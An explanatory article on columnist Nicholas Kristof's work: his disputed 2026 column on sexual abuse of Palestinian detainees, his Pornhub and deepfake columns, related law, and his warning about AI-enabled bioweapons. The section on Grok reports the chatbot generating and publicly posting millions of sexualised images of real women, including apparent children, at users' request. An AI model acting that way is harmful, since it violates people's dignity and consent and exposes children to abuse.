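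He had interviewed 14 men and women who said that Israeli soldiers, prison guards, interrogators or settlers had sexually assaulted them. Some agreed to be named, including Issa Amro, an activist known for nonviolent protest, and Sami al-Sai, a freelance journalist who said that a group of prison guards had assaulted him. News Times' *Palestinians face widespread sexual abuse in Israeli detention system* (2026) quotes Kristof as saying there was "no evidence that Israeli leaders order rapes". But he blamed those leaders for a security system in which such violence had become routine, and he called the United States complicit because American taxpayers help to fund it.

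Kristof also cited several reports. A 2025 UN report, as quoted by the German broadcaster DW, called sexual violence one of Israel's "standard operating procedures". The Israeli human rights group B'Tselem published testimony about sexual violence in prisons in January 2026. The Committee to Protect Journalists surveyed 59 Palestinian journalists released from Israeli custody, of whom 3 per cent (about two people) said they had been raped and 29 per cent reported other sexual violence. In a survey for Save the Children, more than half of the 12- to 17-year-olds who had been in Israeli detention said they had witnessed or experienced sexual violence. A fifth source, the Euro-Med Human Rights Monitor, became a main target of the column's critics.

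One allegation drew the most attention. A journalist from Gaza, whom Kristof did not name, said that guards had stripped, handcuffed and blindfolded him and that a handler had then encouraged a dog to rape him. Kristof added that other prisoners and human rights groups had reported that Israeli forces trained dogs to do this.

### The objections

Israel denied all the allegations. In a statement printed in The Algemeiner's *Israel to Sue New York Times Over Article Alleging Widespread Rape*, its Foreign Ministry called the column "Hamas propaganda" built on "unverified claims" and described Euro-Med as linked to Hamas. It also accused the Times of timing the column to overshadow an Israeli report, released the next day, on sexual violence by Hamas. The Times replied that it had not known the release date. It published a long news article about the report on 12 May.

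Critics also found problems with particular witnesses. The Washington Times (2026) reported that al-Sai had earlier described his assault to B'Tselem without several of the most graphic details he later gave Kristof. Near the end of the column, Kristof quoted Ehud Olmert, a former Israeli prime minister, as saying "Do I believe it happens? Definitely". Olmert complained about this use of his words, saying he had never endorsed the claims about dogs or the abuse of children, or the idea that sexual torture was state policy.

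The details Al-Sai added later call for caution, but they do not show that he invented the attack. He told B'Tselem about the assault itself, and people who have been through something humiliating often leave out details at first. Olmert's complaint is more serious, because readers who came to his answer after the most extreme allegations could easily have thought he was confirming them.

The dog allegation is the weakest part of the column. James Crosby, a former police-dog trainer, thought it "highly unlikely" that anybody could train a dog to do this. Kristof answered that at least three medical journal articles discuss such injuries, and pointed to accounts of dogs used against prisoners in Chile under Augusto Pinochet. The articles are evidence that the injuries can happen, but not that a handler can produce them on command. At an event at Harvard in September, Kristof insisted that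 other sources had independently corroborated the allegation. O'Donoghue (2026) examined those sources for HonestReporting, a pro-Israel media-watch group, and disputed his claim in *Nick Kristof Tried to Defend Infamous “Dog Rape” Column at Harvard*.

The Times stood by the whole column. Kathleen Kingsbury, its Opinion editor, told Semafor that independent sources supported every testimony Kristof had personally reported, and that a second check after publication had found no errors. In its own statement, the paper made the more modest claim that Kristof had checked the accounts with other witnesses "whenever possible", and with relatives and lawyers in whom the victims had confided. A relative can confirm that someone told the same story earlier, which makes later invention less likely, but the relative usually did not see what happened in the cell. Kristof had learned from the Somaly Mam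 affair how much can depend on records a reporter has not seen, and Israel controls most of the relevant records in this case.

His broader claim has much better support. UN investigators and B'Tselem had reported sexual abuse of Palestinian prisoners before he did, and in December 2025 Israel's Office of the Public Defender had reported systematic abuse of these prisoners. Israeli television had broadcast leaked security footage in a case of alleged sexual assault by soldiers at the Sde Teiman detention camp. This evidence shows that the Foreign Ministry was wrong to claim there was "no evidence", though it doesn't confirm the individual stories in the column. Yuli Novak, the director of B'Tselem, said that the Israeli government wanted to "raise the cost of speaking out". Kristof also asked why Israel would not let the Red Cross and lawyers visit the detainees if it believed the allegations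 were false.

Some pro-Palestinian critics thought he had said too little. The legal scholar Noura Erakat, quoted by Truthout, called the column important but objected that it ignored how "unsubstantiated" allegations of mass rape had been used to portray Palestinians as predators. The word "unsubstantiated" is an overstatement, since the UN envoy Pramila Patten found reasonable grounds to believe that sexual violence took place during the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, although she warned that its true extent might never be known. Others asked why the Times had run its own investigation of sexual violence by Hamas as news but Kristof's reporting in the Opinion section. Kingsbury answered that the two sections differ in form and purpose but are equally rigorous.

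Joe Kahn, the executive editor, who runs the newsroom, was asked in July whether he would have published the piece as news. He said the newsroom probably would not have run that exact piece, because human rights and war are Kristof's particular subject as a columnist. He added that his reporters had covered abuses in Israeli prisons "very similarly" and that he trusted his Opinion colleagues to edit with rigour. The full reply is milder than the rebuke suggested by the Jewish Chronicle's *New York Times news chief says he ‘probably wouldn’t have’ published* (2026).

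### The threatened lawsuit

On 14 May, as protesters gathered outside the Times building, the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said he had told his lawyers to consider "the harshest legal action" against the paper and Kristof, according to The American Israelite's *Netanyahu threatens to sue NY Times over Kristof column* (2026). He and his foreign minister then announced that they had ordered a defamation suit against the Times. Netanyahu did not say where Israel would file it, and he had not followed through on a threat in August 2025 to sue the Times over another article, according to The New Arab's *Israel suing NYT for publishing Palestinians' accounts of rape by Israeli forces*. The Times said a suit would have no merit.

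By early June there was little sign of a lawsuit. Qoshe's *Israel vowed to sue over NYT’s abuse allegations* (2026), a copy of a Times of Israel article, explained that Israel would have little chance of winning, if it could file at all, and might have to hand over sensitive information. OpEdNews' *New York Times Doubles Down in Standing by Kristof Piece* (2026), an opinion article from 12 November, found no report that Israel had sued.

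Other critics have put pressure on the company. *NGO Monitor calls for independent probe of 'NYT,' Kristof scandal* (Heritage Florida Jewish News, 2026) reported that members of NGO Monitor, an Israeli research institute, had called for an independent investigation. In July, *Two New Law Firms Threaten New York Times With Shareholder Suit* (Kredo, 2026) described a letter from a shareholder's lawyers demanding the company's internal records to find out whether its board had neglected its duty of oversight. The Times has not retracted the column.

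## What has he written about the harms of AI?

Kristof wrote about sexual abuse online for years before he wrote about AI. On 4 December 2020 he published the column "The Children of Pornhub", about a pornography site that let anyone upload videos and sold advertisements around them. He held the company responsible for what strangers posted on its site, and in 2024 he made much the same argument about AI-made fakes.

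The column opens with Pornhub's cheerful public image and huge traffic, then turns to people whose abuse appeared on the site. Serena Fleites was 14 when she sent a boy naked videos of herself, which ended up on Pornhub. Each time she got them taken down, somebody uploaded them again. She attempted suicide, became addicted to drugs and was living in her car when Kristof interviewed her. A young woman he called Cali said her adoptive family had trafficked her as a child and that recordings of her abuse kept reappearing on the site. She told Kristof, "Pornhub became my trafficker," and *The New Pornography Wars*, a law review article, opens with that quote.

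Kristof said he did not object to pornography made by consenting adults. *A Porn Studies Scholar's Plea to Journalists* quotes the three changes he asked Pornhub to make: take videos only from verified users, prohibit downloads and moderate more. The ban on downloads mattered to people like Fleites because anyone who had saved a video could post it again. He also asked why search engines and credit card companies should support such a business.

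Pornhub announced versions of all three changes four days later. On 10 December Mastercard stopped accepting payments on the site, saying it had found unlawful content there, and Visa suspended use of its cards there while it investigated. Pornhub then removed millions of user-uploaded videos.

The column clearly had a lot to do with this. Both card companies began their reviews after it appeared, according to Bloomberg News' *Mastercard, Visa halt acceptance of their cards on Pornhub* (2020). But others had already put pressure on Pornhub. PayPal had cut off the site in 2019, and Fortune (2020) reported that the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group, had lobbied Visa and Mastercard earlier in the year. In a statement reprinted by Boing Boing (2020), Pornhub traced its new rules to a review by outside experts that began in April, which may be true but doesn't explain why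 the company announced them that week.

### What the critics of the Pornhub column said

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, did not defend Pornhub but objected that payment companies lack the expertise to deal with sexual exploitation and shouldn't have the power to censor (EFF, 2020). The cut-off also hurt performers who had broken no rules, because anyone who sold videos on Pornhub lost the usual way of getting paid. By the company's own count, hundreds of thousands of models relied on it for their living.

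The New Republic accepted that Pornhub had abused and exploited women, but criticised what Kristof left out. He mentioned Traffickinghub, a campaign to close the site, without telling readers that it belonged to Exodus Cry, a Christian group that wants to abolish the whole sex trade. He gave one sentence to a performer's account of what Pornhub had done to her industry. He also approached Rose Kalemba, who had once impersonated a lawyer to get a video of her own rape removed, but used neither her story nor that of Avri Sapir, a survivor she campaigns with. The omission of Exodus Cry matters most, because some readers will have wanted to support the campaign and deserved to know who ran it, though it has no bearing on whether the videos were on the site.

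Some scholars have argued that he blamed pornography for a problem that every site with user uploads has. This criticism is only half fair. In the column, he also criticised Google and noted that Facebook had removed 12.4 million images related to child exploitation in three months, but he proposed remedies only for Pornhub.

Later evidence has mostly supported his central charge. Fleites and 33 other plaintiffs sued MindGeek, Pornhub's owner, in June 2021. In *Documents show why we shouldn't trust porn firms* (2025), Kristof described thousands of pages of internal documents that an Alabama court had released by mistake. In one message, an employee wrote that there was "A LOT of very, very obvious and disturbing" child abuse material on the site. The documents mostly date from 2020 or before, so they are little evidence of how Pornhub has operated since the changes. In September 2025 the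 company, now called Aylo, agreed to pay $5 million to settle claims by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the state of Utah that it had deceived users about its efforts to keep such material off its sites.

### The deepfake column

In his first major column on AI, *The Deepfake Porn of Kids and Celebrities That Gets Millions of Views* (23 March 2024), Kristof argued that people were worrying about deepfakes that might mislead voters while neglecting a far bigger problem, fake sexual images of women and girls.

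One of his two main cases is Francesca Mani, a 14-year-old in New Jersey. Boys at her school had put photographs of her and other girls through a "nudify" program, which uses AI to turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. Her family went to the police and to lawyers, who found no law that the boys had clearly broken.

The other is Breeze Liu, who had worked for a venture capital firm. In 2020 a friend told her that Pornhub had a video of her naked, which somebody had filmed without her knowledge. Other people copied the video to more sites and then apparently used it to make deepfakes of her performing sex acts. The material spread to at least 832 links. Liu climbed a tall building intending to jump, but did not. She later founded Alecto AI, a company whose app helps people find such images of themselves and get them removed. Her case connects the two columns closely, because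 the deepfakes grew out of the earlier abuse.

Kristof describes a small industry of websites. Some host fake sex videos of actresses, singers and politicians, and earn money from advertisements and premium subscriptions. Others sell nudify services. Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, found 34 of these with a combined 24 million visitors in September 2023. Kristof puts much of the blame on search engines because both kinds of site depend on people finding them.

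When Kristof ran one search on Google, seven of the top ten video results were explicit videos of female celebrities. The same search returned ten such videos on Microsoft's Bing and none on Yahoo. He does not give the search terms, and one search is weak evidence of how often this happens. The comparison with Yahoo is still useful because Yahoo has long taken most of its results from Bing, so the difference probably came from filtering, which Google and Bing could also have done. He adds that Google already takes care with some searches, such as by showing a suicide helpline first to people who ask how to kill themselves. Google and Microsoft told him that victims could apply to have links removed and that they were working on more protections. He was "unimpressed", partly because the companies had sent people to the sites.

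Kristof supports criminal penalties but thinks such laws are easy to pass and hard to enforce. He prefers to let victims sue. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law, largely protects internet companies from liability for what other people post. Kristof would amend it to make companies pay for the damage deepfakes cause, and expects they would then police themselves. He also backs Senator Michael Bennet's proposal for a federal agency to oversee technology companies. He asks less of AI developers, mainly that they keep child abuse images out of their training data.

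Liability would probably work on a large company with a lot to lose, and much less well on an anonymous site run from abroad. Kristof doesn't discuss the drawback that a company will remove plenty of lawful material to be safe if it can be sued for leaving an image up but not for taking one down. Congress had already made one exception to Section 230 in 2018, for sex trafficking, with his support. The New Republic argues that the campaign behind it closed the sites where sex workers found clients and left them in more danger. An exception limited to fake sexual images of real people would be narrower, because hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to publish one without consent.

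### Where the 98 per cent comes from

In the column, Kristof writes that 98 per cent of deepfake videos online were pornographic and that 99 per cent of the people targeted were women or girls. He links both figures to *State of Deepfakes*, a 2023 report by Home Security Heroes, a consumer website about security and identity theft. He also links to it for his claims that half an hour is enough to make a one-minute fake sex video from a single photograph and that 74 per cent of people who watch deepfake pornography do not feel guilty.

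Home Security Heroes counted 95,820 videos on sites and channels known for deepfakes, which aren't a random sample of the internet. Sites devoted to fake pornography label their videos, which makes them easy to count, while a deepfake used to cheat a company or sent around a private chat group will never appear in the total. The count also leaves out sound recordings, including the fake Biden robocall that Kristof mentions in his first sentence. The 99 per cent refers to people in pornographic deepfakes, though his wording doesn't make this clear.

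The figures are still good evidence that sexual deepfakes were very common in 2023 and that nearly all the victims were female. Deeptrace, a company that detected deepfakes, had found in 2019 that 96 per cent of the videos it counted were pornographic. But neither count shows that sexual deepfakes do more harm than political ones, since a single fake of a candidate might reach millions of voters. The pornographic share has almost certainly fallen from 98 per cent since 2023, because ordinary people now make realistic AI videos of every kind, though the number of victims may have grown.

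### The Take It Down Act and Grok

After the column was published, the Take It Down Act made it a federal crime to knowingly publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of a person without their consent, including AI-made images. President Trump signed the act on 19 May 2025. The maximum prison sentence is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Since 19 May 2026, the act has also required platforms to remove such an image, and try to find copies, within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. The FTC enforces this part and can seek fines of more than $50,000 for each violation. Civil liberties groups, including EFF, warned that people would use the 48-hour rule to get lawful images taken down, because the act has few safeguards against false requests.

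There is no good evidence that Kristof's column led to the act. Senator Ted Cruz, who sponsored it, traced it to Elliston Berry, a Texas student who had an experience much like Mani's. Mani and her mother also campaigned for it, but they had begun visiting legislators before Kristof wrote about them. In July 2024 Google announced changes to its search rankings that it said had cut people's exposure to explicit results in searches for deepfakes by more than 70 per cent. Kristof had asked for such changes, although Google had told him in March that new safeguards were on the way.

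Unlike the approach he preferred, the act relies on prosecutors and the FTC and gives victims no new right to sue. Its removal rule applies to services that mainly host users' material, so it probably does not cover search engines, which he blamed most. A separate bill, the DEFIANCE Act, passed the Senate in January 2026 and would let victims sue the people who make or share sexual deepfakes of them. It comes closer to what he wanted, but it targets individuals and leaves Section 230 unchanged.

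The Senate passed that bill during a scandal about Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. From late December 2025, users replied to photographs of women on X by asking Grok to undress the women or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, checked a sample of 20,000 images and estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group did not look at the prompts, so its total includes an unknown number of images that were not altered photographs of real people.

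X first limited the feature to paying subscribers and then, in mid-January, said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot, and regulators in Britain, California and the European Union opened investigations.

Kristof wrote in 2024 that AI companies "aren't as culpable as Google". This was reasonable when the worst tools belonged to obscure websites, but it doesn't fit Grok, because one group of companies supplied the AI, carried out the request and published the picture to a huge audience. Section 230 may also matter less here, because it covers what other people post. Senator Ron Wyden, who helped write it, says it does not protect the output of a company's own chatbot. The Take It Down Act covers nudity and sexual acts, so it would not apply to many of the bikini pictures.

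### A virus for $100,000

Kristof's other major AI column, "A.I. May Save Us, or May Construct Viruses to Kill Us", appeared on 27 July 2024. He had just attended the annual meeting of the Aspen Strategy Group, a bipartisan security policy forum of which he is a member. One speaker, Jason Matheny, the president of the security research institute RAND, estimated that someone might now be able to use AI to develop a virus that could kill millions of people for less than $100,000. A vaccine or drug to stop it could cost billions.

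The estimate reminded Kristof of his time in Tokyo, when the sect Aum Shinrikyo attacked the subway and killed 13 people. Matheny told him that such a group could now do "orders of magnitude more damage". Kristof also worried about governments. Countries have mostly avoided biological weapons because a disease can spread back to whoever released it, but a virus made to harm one ethnic group, or even one person, would weaken that restraint. He noted that a retired Chinese general had raised the idea of ethnic targeting, and suggested that classified assessments of Chinese research might explain why the Pentagon sees China as the main long-term biological threat. That explanation is a guess, and he gave no evidence that such a weapon exists or could work.

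Kristof does not explain in the column how Matheny arrived at $100,000. His only comparison is to a research team that made horsepox, a relative of smallpox, in six months for about the same sum. The team were experienced virologists who did this years before ChatGPT. The estimate may be roughly right for people who already have the skills and a laboratory, but then AI isn't the reason for the low cost. Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and far more than $100,000, and its attempts at biological attacks all failed. The government's suspect in the 2001 anthrax attacks, which Kristof had written about in 2002, was an Army specialist. Lack of skill has mostly held attackers back, so the important question about AI is how much skill it can supply.

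The evidence was weak when Kristof wrote. Six months earlier, RAND itself had published an experiment in which teams planned a biological attack on paper, some with chatbots and some with only the internet. The chatbots made no significant difference to how workable the plans were. Kristof does not mention the experiment, which would have helped readers judge the estimate.

Concern has grown a great deal since then. Perrigo (2025), in *In the Loop*, described a survey of experts who judged that recent progress in AI could make a human-caused pandemic five times as likely as a year before. The median expert had put the risk at 0.3 per cent a year, rising to 1.5 per cent once AI could match a team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, and one model turned out to have done so already. The experts thought strong safeguards would remove most of the extra risk. The *International AI Safety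 Report*, published in February 2026, noted that several companies had added protections to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. In August the Washington Examiner's *New AI-generated viruses spark biosafety fears* (2026) reported that biosafety experts were alarmed by the use of AI to create viruses that do not exist in nature.

The best evidence on the other side is a trial that the research group Active Site published in February 2026. It gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt standard biology tasks. About 5 per cent of those with AI completed the core tasks, against 7 per cent of those with only the internet, a difference small enough to be due to chance. People with AI got somewhat further on some steps. But they were using models from the middle of 2025, and newer ones are much more capable,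 so the result is less informative about AI today.

Kristof was right to take the danger seriously, and he did so earlier than most columnists. The specific figure is much less well supported, since none of these assessments includes a price for a weapon. The figure is best read as one well-informed person's warning.

### Jobs, surveillance and the race with China

The rest of the July column briefly covers what AI might do. Kristof hopes it will improve education, prevent car accidents and cure cancers. His best example is AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. It does in minutes what used to take scientists years or decades, and researchers have used it in work on a malaria vaccine. He is even a little hopeful about robot soldiers, because although they would be heartless, they would not rape and might be less prone than people to the rage that leads to massacres.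 He doesn't consider that a government could order robots to carry out a massacre that human soldiers might refuse to commit.

He worries that truck drivers, lawyers and "perhaps even coders" will lose their jobs to AI. He draws on the same history as in *Tightrope*, arguing that American officials failed to foresee that trade with China would destroy factory jobs and apparently lead to more deaths from drugs, alcohol and suicide. He also writes about surveillance, recalling that Liu Xiaobo, the Chinese dissident and Nobel laureate, called the internet "God's gift to the Chinese people". Liu died in custody, and China went on to use AI to watch its citizens more closely.

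He also cites a study in which GPT-4, given basic facts about people, was "about 80% more likely" than a human to persuade them. He seems to mean an experiment by Salvi and colleagues, who found that the odds of persuasion were about 80 per cent higher, which is a smaller effect. If a human persuades half of an audience, 80 per cent higher odds would mean persuading about 64 per cent of it, while "80% more likely" would mean 90 per cent.

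Kristof concludes that the United States must stay ahead of China in AI. He praises President Biden for restricting China's access to advanced chips and for issuing an executive order on AI safety. He does not mention that RAND, the institute run by his main source, helped draft the order, as Politico had reported in December 2023. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and that December he agreed to let Nvidia sell China a more powerful chip than the earlier rules allowed.

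The argument for staying ahead of China fits his fears about surveillance and Chinese weapons. But staying ahead would do much less to stop a sect with $100,000, which could use an American model as easily as a Chinese one, and a race gives companies a reason to release models before testing them properly. Kristof recognizes some of this. He doubts that technology companies can govern themselves, citing their record on deepfakes and child exploitation, and agrees with Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, that they should not decide the world's fate "without constraint". However, he says only that the country will need "new systems" of governance, which is vaguer than his deepfake column, where he named a law to amend.

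In both columns, the danger comes from people who misuse AI or profit from its misuse. Kristof does not discuss whether AI systems might escape human control, which many researchers regard as one of the main risks. The July 2024 column is his latest known piece chiefly about AI, and he may have changed his mind since. His recent work has mostly been about other subjects. In SCETV's *Nicholas Kristof on the Front Lines of the World’s Deadliest Crises* (July 2026), he talked about Sudan and the people harmed by cuts to American aid.
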